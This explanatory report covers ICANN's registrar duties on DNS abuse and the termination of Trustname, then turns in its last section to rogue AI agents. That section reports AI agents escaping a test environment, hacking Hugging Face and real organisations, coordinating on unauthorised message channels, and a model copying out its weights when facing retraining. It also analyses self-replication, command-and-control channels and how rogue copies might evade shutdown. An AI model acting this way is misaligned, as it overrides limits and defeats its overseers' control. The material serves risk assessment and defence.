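Section 3.18.1 of the Registrar Accreditation Agreement still requires registrars to investigate abuse reports promptly and respond to them appropriately. Section 3.18.2 adds a new duty that applies once a registrar has "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain name for DNS abuse. The registrar must then promptly take whatever appropriate action is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt that use. NCSG, which represents non-commercial users at ICANN, quotes section 3.18.2 in its comments on later policy work.

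ICANN's *New Report* (2024) explains that registries for generic top-level domains also have to act on well-evidenced abuse. A registry can meet this duty by passing the evidence to the registrar or acting against the domain, so the amendments did not settle the old argument over whether registries should act first.

According to GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), evidence is actionable if the registrar has enough readily available information to reasonably decide whether the abuse is happening. The evidence can come from an outsider's report or from the registrar's own checks. A screenshot of a fake bank login page, with its web address and the bank's name, would normally be enough, but an email that only calls a site a scam would not.

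The word "appropriate" lets a registrar use its judgement. If a florist's website is hacked, for example, the registrar can leave the domain working and alert the florist and the hosting company.

The contracts cover only the five kinds of DNS abuse on ICANN's list, not other website content. An unlicensed pharmacy like those that once relied on fast flux could fall outside the list, because spam that only advertises pills does not count. The amendments also do not apply to country-code domains such as Freenom's.

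They also set no deadline for stopping the abuse, so ICANN has to decide case by case what "promptly" means. The delays it has found too long are the clearest guide.

### Many inquiries, few breach notices

ICANN usually begins with a private inquiry to the registrar. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it sends further notices and may then publish a notice of breach, which normally gives the registrar 21 days to fix the problem. After that, ICANN can end the registrar's accreditation.

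In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domain names and the removal of over 350 phishing sites. By 5 April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 and resolved more than 480, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a registrar's summary of ICANN's figures. These investigations contributed to action against more than 25,000 names.

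New investigations fell from 32 a month in the first half-year to about 19 a month afterwards, while domain names per investigation rose from roughly 14 to 66. ICANN may have started to pursue larger cases, though the first count left out hundreds of names in cases that were still open.

Interisle counted 8.5 million blocklisted names among those registered in 2025, but comparing that figure with the 25,000 doesn't show how well the duty works, because registrars suspend most abusive names without hearing from ICANN. Complaint counts are also a poor measure. ICANN (2026) cautions that a complaint is not necessarily a valid or actionable allegation. In July 2026, it received 750 complaints about abuse and closed 418 before sending a first notice, though some of those 418 may have arrived in earlier months.

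Most abuse cases against registrars end without a public breach notice. Between September 2024 and August 2025, ICANN sent registrars 266 first notices about phishing, 45 second notices and 11 third notices, but published only three breach notices over phishing (ICANN, 2025). The NetBeacon institute collects abuse reports and passes them to registrars. Its *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) lists breach notices to the registrars Aceville in September 2024 and Ultahost in February 2025, which match the first two of the three.

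The steep drop after the first notice suggests that most registrars act once ICANN contacts them. But a registrar could ignore every report until ICANN wrote and then suspend only the name in question, by which time a phisher who needed it for a few hours would have lost nothing. Registrars that nobody complains about to ICANN might also escape its attention. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (April 2026) set out a plan to look for violations that complaints and audits miss.

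ICANN terminates registrars fairly often, but until August 2026 it had never terminated one for failing to act on DNS abuse. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) lists eleven termination notices in April 2026 alone. Murphy (2026) reported that four registrars that had lost their accreditation by 29 May had not paid their fees and managed no generic domain names.

### A registrar that wanted three court orders

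The first was Fewmoretaps OÜ, an Estonian company that traded as Trustname.com. It signed its agreement with ICANN on 12 January 2024, less than three months before the amendments took effect. It managed fewer than 1,500 generic domain names, compared with 281,000 for EstDomains.

Trustname advertised its reluctance to act on abuse reports. Murphy (2026), in *"Bulletproof" registrar gets an ICANN bollocking*, quotes the company describing itself as a registrar for businesses that "often face false or bad-faith abuse reports". It hid customers behind two proxy services, one in the United States and one in Saint Kitts and Nevis, which it chose because court orders were hard to get there. Trustname said on its website that it would act against a domain only in extreme cases, such as after its own investigation and court orders from both of those countries and Estonia. Under what it called a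 "Golden Principle of Self-Doubt", even customers who seriously broke its rules could move their domains to another registrar instead of losing them.

ICANN's contracts allowed some of Trustname's practices. For example, Trustname disregarded copyright complaints, which the contracts don't require registrars to act on. But a registrar that waited for three court orders before stopping phishing would breach the 2024 duty.

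ICANN pressed Trustname privately for months before publishing anything. Trustname had closed some abuse reports without investigating them because the sender used a free email service, and dismissed others for "lack of evidence" without explaining what was missing. On 16 February 2026, Trustname introduced a plan to fix these problems, but complaints continued.

On 10 June, ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) described four cases. In one, Trustname had already confirmed that a customer had registered a domain to distribute malware and was using it for nothing else. Trustname told the customer to remove any malicious content instead of suspending the domain, and added that further action would depend on a request from ICANN. It also warned that a suspension could follow within three business days and advised the customer to be "fully ready for domain migration".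 This gave the customer time to move the domain to another registrar before any suspension.

Another reporter supplied digital fingerprints and file details for malware samples, and was told that the case had closed because of an invalid "support code". Trustname later told ICANN that it had investigated that report. In a third case, someone tried to collect domain owners' personal information by impersonating an organisation that settles domain name disputes, and Trustname acted only after ICANN intervened. ICANN also complained that Trustname had quoted it out of context to customers and reporters, in a way that could suggest ICANN approved of the company's decisions.

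ICANN sent Trustname a second notice on 26 June, before the deadline for answering the first. It concerned domains that imitated banks and a government tax agency. The reporter had given Trustname the web addresses, the names of the institutions and screenshots of the fake login pages, but Trustname asked for evidence it already had. Trustname suspended the domains after ICANN contacted it, several weeks after the first reports. It admitted that this was not prompt and listed new measures it had taken that month, but ICANN could not see how they differed from its earlier measures.

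The third notice, on 16 July, concerned a single domain that Trustname itself had found was used for phishing and stealing payment card details. Trustname had all the information it needed by 2 July but did not confirm the abuse until 11 July. It then reported that it had suspended the domain by setting the clientHold status code. ICANN checked on 13 July and found the domain still active. Trustname replied the next day that it had removed the code by accident and had now restored it, but the domain still worked. Trustname suspended it only after another message from ICANN.

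These cases help show what "promptly" means in practice. ICANN considered nine days too long to investigate a well-documented report. It also considered three business days too long to wait once the registrar had confirmed that the customer registered the name for malware and that suspending it would harm nobody else. Neither finding settles whether a registrar may take 24 or 48 hours.

ICANN sent Trustname a fourth breach notice on 26 August. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that ICANN terminated the registrar's agreement the next day. The four notices came within 78 days and were more than any other registrar had received under the abuse rules. ICANN's grounds were that Trustname had failed to fix earlier breaches and had committed at least three fundamental and material breaches within twelve months. Trustname lost its accreditation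 because of how it handled abuse, whereas EstDomains had lost its accreditation because of its president's fraud conviction.

ICANN also cited figures from Domain Metrica, its public tool for tracking abuse. The median share of Trustname's domains reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% in January to about 10% in August. With 1,500 names, that would be an increase from about 10 to 150. The company's advertising may have attracted phishers. The share could also have risen because honest customers left after the breach notices became public, and not every reported domain is used for phishing. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with Trustname's assurance that its new procedures were working.

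Trustname's accreditation ended on 11 September, 93 days after its first breach notice, while EstDomains lost its accreditation 27 days after its first notice. A conviction is quicker to establish than a pattern of slow responses. The newer process also gave Trustname several chances to improve, and its customers could keep phishing in the meantime.

ICANN planned to move the remaining names to another registrar under the transfer procedure it had used for EstDomains. According to NetBeacon, the new registrar could stop customers from transferring their names again for 60 days. There seems to be no public record of which registrar received the names or how many it later suspended. Unlike Directi in 2008, the new registrar would have a contractual duty to stop phishing on those names if someone reported it with good evidence. Trustname's most careful criminal customers had probably already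 left, since the company had given them time.

NetBeacon concluded that the amendments "have teeth". That is true against a registrar that advertises its refusal to cooperate, as Trustname did, but Trustname had fewer names in total than many single batches of malicious names contain. A large registrar can sell thousands of names to the same criminal and still comply with the contract, as long as it promptly suspends each one that somebody reports.

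### Checking the names linked to a reported one

Suppose a phisher buys 300 domain names through one account and a bank proves that one of them leads to a fake login page. The registrar has to act on that name, but the contract does not require it to look at the other 299. The bank, or another victim, has to find and report each of them.

The GNSO, ICANN's policy body for generic domain endings, began work on this gap on 11 December 2025, and its working group published an initial report on 18 August 2026. The proposal would require a registrar with actionable evidence of abuse on one domain to investigate others that appear linked to it. This requirement would not apply where an attacker had taken over a legitimate owner's domain.

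The registrar would look for links between domains in information it can reasonably access, such as customer accounts, owners' details, name servers and spelling patterns. The GNSO group let registrars choose which signs to check because they hold different data, and it did not want every report to lead to a review of all the registrar's domains. A registrar that sells through resellers could let them do the checks but would remain responsible for the result.

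The check would cover only names at the same registrar. If the phisher split the 300 names evenly among three registrars, a report to one of them would expose at most 100. Buyers like FUNNULL already spread their names across registrars, although this takes more work than using one account.

A link between domains can also be misleading. A web-design firm might register 200 clients' domains through one reseller account, and one dishonest client would not make the other 199 suspicious. Many unrelated owners use the same privacy service or name servers. The draft warns registrars about such cases and advises them to use only the personal data they need.

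ICANN's technical office tested how many links between domain registrations are visible without access to customer accounts, owners' names or payment details. CircleID described the results in *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* on 6 October 2026, the day ICANN published the study. The researchers started with recently registered generic domain names that had appeared on blocklists in late September 2025, at a rate of about 4,000 a day.

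The researchers used three methods, which Domain Brief, a German industry newsletter, explains in detail in *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden*. In two of them, they looked for names bought in quick succession at the same registrar with the same name servers; the stricter one allowed no more than five seconds between purchases. In the third, they looked for names that began using the same combination of IP address and name server on the same day. They then compared spellings to weed out coincidences.

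The researchers found at least one linked domain for 56.4% of the reported names. The share was 57% for phishing and 43% for malware and botnets, though the second figure comes from a small sample. The method would have detected only 4.6% of the reported names before blocklists did. Many registries sent ICANN their registration data only once a week at the time, so some batches were in use before the researchers could have seen them. They estimated that the share would have been 10% if the data had arrived within 30 minutes.

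For each reported domain name, the strictest method found an average of 2.32 others that were not yet on any blocklist. Many of these came from one campaign that registered random six-character names, sometimes more than 6,000 in a burst. Excluding that campaign lowers the average from 2.53 to 1.54 when the starting names come from commercial blocklists, and from 4.39 to 0.99 when they come from free ones. The additional names were suspicious, but the study did not establish that all were malicious.

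The 4.6% figure is weak evidence against the proposed duty. A registrar sees its own sales immediately and knows which account bought each domain, so it should be able to find more links, and find them sooner, than researchers using week-old public data. But it would start checking only after someone had produced evidence against the first domain. The duty would therefore mainly help remove the rest of a batch and would not better protect the first victims.

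According to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*, comments on the draft mostly support the idea but disagree about how much a link between domains should prove. Fatima Cambronero argued that a link should justify investigating a second domain but not suspending it. Karen Yousefi warned that mistaken links could disrupt honest owners' sites, and Laura Ndubi wanted owners to be able to challenge a registrar's decision. The internet providers' group at ICANN asked for counts of false positives and successful appeals. The ICANN Business Constituency (2026), which represents companies that use domain names, wanted mandatory action within a fixed time, with protections for owners.

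Cambronero's distinction protects owners with little downside, because an investigation alone does not take a site offline. But it doesn't solve the problem of names that criminals have bought but not yet used. These names have no phishing page to photograph, and security tools often don't notice malicious names until weeks after registration. If registrars need separate proof of abuse for every name, they will have to leave many unused ones alone. A reasonable compromise would be to let registrars place a temporary hold on strongly linked names, such as those with the same unusual spelling that the same buyer registered within minutes of each other, and let the owner quickly challenge it.

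No registrar has to carry out these checks yet. The GNSO opened a 40-day comment period in August, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*. The working group has to consider the responses before it writes its final report, which is scheduled for September 2027 according to the timeline in ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1*. The GNSO's council and ICANN's board would then have to approve the policy, and registrars would need time to adopt it.

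Another gap remains for botnets. ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on a PDP on DNS Abuse* (2025) notes that police who want to block the domain names that botnet malware generates still have to approach each registry individually, much as they did for Avalanche. Linked-domain checks would do little to help, because malware can generate names that nobody has registered.

### Whether to check buyers before the sale

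All these duties begin after a criminal has bought a name. Interisle's researchers want more done to prevent the sale, and they estimate that criminals bought up to 20% of the generic names registered in 2025. Christian Dawson, executive director of the i2Coalition, a trade association for domain and internet infrastructure companies, criticised that estimate in July 2026. In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, he objected that a broad set of blocklists measures something different from DNS abuse as the contracts define it. A listing may reflect a name's poor reputation without giving a registrar enough evidence to suspend it.

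Karen Rose and Greg Aaron of Interisle replied in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that security professionals build these lists from abuse they have observed, and that network operators rely on them to protect billions of users. They thought the lists missed abusive domains more often than they wrongly included legitimate ones. They also accused Dawson of taking too narrow a view of what registrars could do and of focusing on removing names after the damage had begun.

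Dawson is right that a blocklist entry should not lead automatically to suspension. A mail filter that wrongly rejects a message does less harm than a registrar that wrongly takes down a company's website and email. The lists also include spam that the contracts do not cover. But the objection is weaker against checks before a sale. A registrar can pause an order for 10,000 meaningless names and ask who the buyer is without proof of phishing, and an honest customer would lose only some time.

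Overreach is a more serious concern if registrars use such checks to turn away unpopular customers. ARTICLE 19 (2026), which campaigns for freedom of expression, treats restrictions imposed through the DNS as a form of censorship. Identity checks could also expose dissidents who need to hide their names. Limiting sudden bulk orders would avoid most of these problems, since dissidents seldom need hundreds of domains.

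The GNSO has approved a second policy process that could lead to limits of this kind. It concerns unrestricted access to the APIs that customers use to register names automatically, and it will start when the council decides that the first process leaves enough people and time for it. Checking new accounts before granting this access would slow bulk buyers without much affecting someone who wants one name.

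Article 28 of the European Union's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, requires member states to make registries and registrars keep accurate registration data and publish their procedures for verifying it. Unlike ICANN's amendments, it also covers country-code domains such as .de. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

The directive leaves companies to decide much of how they verify buyers' details. Its introductory text suggests that they verify at least one way of contacting the buyer and lets them do so before or after registration. Confirming an email address would catch an invented one, but a phisher can open a real mailbox in minutes. Identity checks like Denmark's are much stronger, though a criminal with convincing stolen documents might still pass them.

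## What resilient domain names would and would not give rogue AI agents

Identity checks assume that the buyer of a domain name is a person or a company. In April 2026, Cloudflare's registrar launched a service that lets AI agents search for and register names, according to Domain Name Wire's *Cloudflare launches domain registration API* (2026). An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or paying for things online. In the intended use, someone building a website asks an agent for a suitable name, approves the price and lets the agent buy it. Cloudflare instructs agents to get the user's permission, but makes the user responsible for ensuring that the agent does so. Cloudflare also lets agents open accounts and start paid subscriptions, with human approval optional.

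Some researchers worry about a rogue AI population, meaning copies of an AI system that run, pay for themselves and spread outside the control of any developer or owner. People would try to shut such a population down, as they did with botnets. Some botnets survived for years with the help of fast flux, algorithmically generated domain names and careless registrars. The same methods could help rogue agents with tasks that require strangers to find them, but would do much less to protect the computers the agents run on.

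### The scenario and its tests

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the scenario in 2024 as the rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a threat from autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. To copy itself fully, an agent needs its model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and a computer powerful enough to run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models.

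*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying, without supervision, a complete working copy of itself on other machines, including the weights and the software that runs them. *Personality self-replicators* describes a lighter version, in which the agent consists of about 50 kilobytes of text files that shape how an existing model behaves, so a copy needs only the files and access to the model. These agents are almost as portable as the 11-kilobyte relay program that Salusky examined in 2006. At first, though, most would probably call a commercial model over the internet, and the company that runs it could stop them by closing their accounts. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that this dependence will fade as open-weight models improve.

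In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, setting up the model on new computers, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. A model can meet that threshold by succeeding on only 7% of tries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the models did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently on other tasks. RepliBench also tested each skill separately, while a real agent would have to use them one after another.

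### What agents have done so far

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps by telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, an agent running the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs, and one running the smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%. If refusals count as failures, the rates are 7% and 27%.

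In another test, the smaller model copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first prompt. The researchers had stored the next target's address on each machine, so the copies needed no domain name of their own. But every target had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have.

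In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine. They released it in 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 computers and smaller devices, all with common weaknesses. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, because it could read the published warnings about them. WannaCry, by contrast, used a fixed method of attack, and a patch stopped it.

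The largest known incident outside a laboratory began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI reports that agents escaped on 8 July through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold answers to the test, and they broke into parts of its systems from 11 to 13 July. The agents coordinated the hack on an unauthorised message board, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging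 Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Anthropic then looked through 141,006 of its own test runs. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the company found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into a system and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened, from a full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, but their models still ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop the tests and shut the models down when it realised on 20 July what the agents had done.

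| Part of the scenario | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems | Observed | The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents |
| An agent copies its model to a hacked machine, and the copy repeats the process | Observed in laboratories, on weak targets | Air and colleagues; Guan and colleagues |
| An agent decides to replicate without instructions or special prompting | Not seen in the UK institute's evaluations up to 2025 | Air and colleagues |
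| Copies pay for themselves and survive for months | Inferred | No known case |
| Copies use fast flux or a negligent registrar to stay reachable | Inferred | No known case |

The third row needs a qualification. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which an older Claude model copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents implying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. There is little evidence on how often conditions like these would arise in ordinary use.

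### Who opens the connection

None of these studies examined which of an agent's tasks would need a domain name. Whether a task needs one depends on who starts the connection. An agent that rents a computer, sends a payment or calls an online service contacts another company's server, so it looks up that company's domain name and doesn't need its own. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent relied on Hugging Face's stable public domain name because it downloaded the model from there instead of copying it from the first machine.

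A domain name is useful when other people have to reach the agent. Customers need somewhere to place orders, phishing victims need a link that opens, and people replying to the agent's emails need an address that still works. The agent could instead use a marketplace account, an email service or a free subdomain, but the company providing it could close the account.

Copies of a rogue agent may also need to find one another. Malware looks for its controller only where its code directs it, but language-model agents are more flexible. On OpenAI's systems, one agent left a note asking for a file, and others later found such notes and began leaving their own, although nobody had given them a place to exchange messages.

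The agents also controlled Hugging Face's machines without buying a domain. They planted a program there that checked a public dataset on Hugging Face for commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described "self-migrating command-and-control staged on public services". A registrar could have suspended only the domain names of large, legitimate platforms. The platforms themselves could delete the accounts and files, so this method was convenient but not especially resilient.

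The cost of domain names would hardly limit agents that did need them. Air and colleagues put the price of renting the single data-centre processor that ran the smaller Qwen model at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $8,800 to $17,500 a year. An agent that had to replace a one-dollar domain every five and a half hours, the median life of a phishing link in Lee and colleagues' data, would spend about $1,600 a year. Many copies of the agent could share that domain, but each copy that ran its own model would need its own computer.

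### Relays can hide a computer but not replace it

Guan and colleagues' worm is the closest known parallel to a fast-flux network. Machines with powerful graphics processors (GPUs) ran the large models that did the worm's reasoning. Weaker devices extended the worm's reach and sent their queries to those machines, much as flux agents passed requests to a mothership.

In both cases the weak devices are easy to replace, and the operation depends on the stronger machines. But a fast-flux operator needed only a few ordinary hidden servers, while each independent copy of a capable model needs a machine with a lot of memory. The larger Qwen model's file was about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte for each of its 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). At the same ratio, the 27-billion-parameter model would take about 27 gigabytes.

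The table compares those sizes with common devices. The memory figures for the router and the PC are rough estimates rather than published measurements. The comparison ignores the memory each machine needs for everything else, so the true numbers would be higher.

| Machine | Memory | Machines needed for the 119 GB model | Machines needed for the 27 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | About 0.5 GB | 238 | 54 |
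| Home PC | About 16 GB | 8 | 2 |
| Data-centre GPU in Palisade's tests | 80 GB | 2 | 1 |

Splitting a model among many machines would lose the main strength of fast flux, which is that a site needs only one working relay. A model split among eight home PCs works only when all eight are online. If each PC is online 70% of the time, that happens about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). Spare machines would help but would make the network larger.

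It would also be slow. If each of 238 routers took 50 milliseconds to pass its partial result to the next, one pass through the model would take about 12 seconds. A language model needs one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a 1,000-token reply would take more than three hours, even if the routers' weak processors added no delay.

Better small models could change this comparison. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's security testers ran capable models on cheap TV boxes and warned that small models might soon spread across such devices by themselves. *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that small models could set up the software needed to run a model on different kinds of hardware. Criminals already control many TV boxes, as Quad9's blocked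 lookups showed. A model that runs on a TV box may still be too weak to break into the next one, but such models are getting closer to being able to. Air and colleagues also note that high-end home graphics cards could run their two smaller working models.

For now, an AI population would need GPU machines, and relays would not hide those machines from their owners. A cloud company can see which customer is using a processor and how that customer pays. The owner of a hacked server may notice that it has slowed down or that somebody has copied 119 gigabytes onto it. At 20 megabits a second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection, the copying alone would take about 13 hours. A fast data-centre link could finish in about 16 minutes, and an AI company might not think the traffic unusual because, as Air and colleagues point out, large model transfers are routine there. They also note that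 their agents used several methods, and they put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes.

A domain name would help the weak devices in a worm like this find a new GPU machine after losing the old one. But if the cloud company had closed the account and no other GPU machine was available, the devices would have nothing to connect to, even if the name still resolved.

A population of rogue AI agents without an owner would also differ from a botnet, which has an operator. Police could arrest people behind Avalanche, but with an ownerless population they would have to rely on removing machines, accounts and names. However, a botnet's operator can rebuild it after losing every infected machine, while an ownerless population that lost every copy would have nobody to rebuild it.

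### Whether agents would win the contest over names

An AI agent would not buy names much faster than criminals already do. The buyer of the 10,848 .bond names registered them within hours, presumably with an ordinary script. Language models would make more difference to work that people still do by hand, as Rock Phish's members apparently did when they bought domain names. An agent could buy the next name as soon as the last one failed, answer a registrar's questions at any hour, and open accounts elsewhere when complaint handlers learned to recognise its sites.

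Speed has limited value, though. An agent might save most of the 20 minutes that the parcel-company phisher lost when a server went down. But if a registrar suspended the domain name, the agent, like a person, would have to resend every message.

Agents could also invent many customers, each with its own email address and writing style. Identity checks like Denmark's would still be an obstacle, and every account would need a means of payment. Cloudflare's permission step would not restrain an agent without an owner, because there would be nobody to ask for permission. But buying a domain would leave an account and a payment record that investigators could request.

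Contract rules might be a weaker defence than they appear. If copies of a rogue agent ran on hacked machines and used a domain to exchange orders, the domain would probably count as botnet control, and a registrar with good evidence would have to act. If the copies instead rented their computers and sold translations through an ordinary website, the rules might not apply. Running without an owner is not on ICANN's list of DNS abuse, so it would not by itself oblige a registrar to suspend the name, though false registration details might. No regulator seems to have considered such a case.

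Any use of the public DNS would leave records that help defenders, and ICANN's researchers have used such records to link malicious names. If copies of one model tended to choose similar names, linking them might be easier, though nobody seems to have tested this. In the July incident, OpenAI's server name and a shared account on another platform appeared in both companies' investigations and helped to connect the two investigations. Resolvers can also block names automatically, without waiting for a person to act.

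Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, which refused to process the attackers' commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

A sinkhole might offer the best estimate of a rogue population's size. If copies regularly looked up a domain name that defenders had seized, each would reveal its IP address, as Andromeda's machines did. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts only active systems that can help add others as members of a population. By that definition, the sinkhole's count could be too high for a worm like Guan and colleagues', where many weak devices might contact the sinkhole while only a few machines ran a model. The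 count could also be too low, because several agents on one server could share an address, and copies that never used the name, including any that avoided domain names altogether, would not appear.

### The case for alarm and the case for doubt

People who are alarmed stress that the technical pieces now exist and are improving quickly. In Palisade's tests, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Opus models set up a working copy of a Qwen model rose from 6% to 81% between releases nine months apart. Air and colleagues warn that once an agent leaves its original computers and begins to replicate, "there is no single off switch". Guan and colleagues argue that safety controls at commercial AI companies cannot stop a worm that runs its own open-weight model on stolen machines. Crawley and Tanaka cite a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of agents could take over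 internet infrastructure through persistent botnets.

In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts' median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled if the ability to build such worms became widely available. Their estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the estimates highly uncertain. The estimates also cover worms that people release on purpose, so they do not show that agents are likely to spread on their own initiative.

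Doubters think the evidence falls well short of the scenario. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". Only two of the studies addressed it, and they pointed in opposite directions, though RepliBench counted only as weak evidence against. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event, and covers systems available up to mid-2025. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not reliably combine the necessary skills over long periods in the real world. Five months later, OpenAI's agents sustained a complex attack for days, which weakened that judgement, though they did so on computers that OpenAI supplied.

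Some critics also question how people describe the danger. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI getting out of control. McKerchar regards the OpenAI incident as a failure of containment and argues that ordinary security measures still decide the outcome. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an anthropomorphism that obscures other issues.

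For domain names, the experts' worry about criminals is the more pressing one. A criminal who uses agents for phishing needs victims to reach a site, already knows how to buy names and has a reason to keep the operation going. Registrars and resolver operators would face more of the abuse they see now, even if no agent ever runs without an owner.

The disagreement over rogue populations comes down partly to how quickly copies appear and disappear. Crawley and Tanaka express this as

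growth per interval = (copies added per success × chance of success) − share of copies lost.

Palisade's results suggest that rogue agents could multiply easily if they never ran out of badly protected GPU servers. Suppose each copy tries to replicate once an hour, and defenders take a median of ten days to find a copy, the figure that Air and colleagues cite for ordinary intrusions at companies. About 0.3% of copies would disappear each hour, so the population would grow if more than 0.3% of attempts succeeded. On the third machine in Palisade's chain, 6% of attempts still succeeded, or 1.4% if refusals count as failures. Air and colleagues think that finding badly protected GPU servers is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

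A resilient domain name could reduce losses among copies that would otherwise lose contact with the rest, but not among those that a hosting company disconnects. If lost contact caused half of all losses and a domain name prevented all of those, the success rate needed for growth would fall by half. That rate would not change for self-contained copies like Palisade's, which did not depend on contact with the others.

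Contact might matter more than this because, in Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents that share discoveries succeed more often as their group grows. A large population may therefore expand while a small one of equally capable agents dies out. They present the model as a simple theory, not a forecast. Suppose 5% of copies disappear in each interval, and the chance of success is 3% for copies working alone and 8% for copies working together. If each success adds one copy per member, the copies grow by 3% per interval together and shrink by 2% alone. Seizing a domain name that they all used to communicate could therefore turn growth into decline, even if no machines were removed.

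That would work only if the copies had no other way to communicate. OpenAI took its agents' first message board offline on 5 July 2026 and resumed the tests two days later. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave each other messages, and new agents were joining in.
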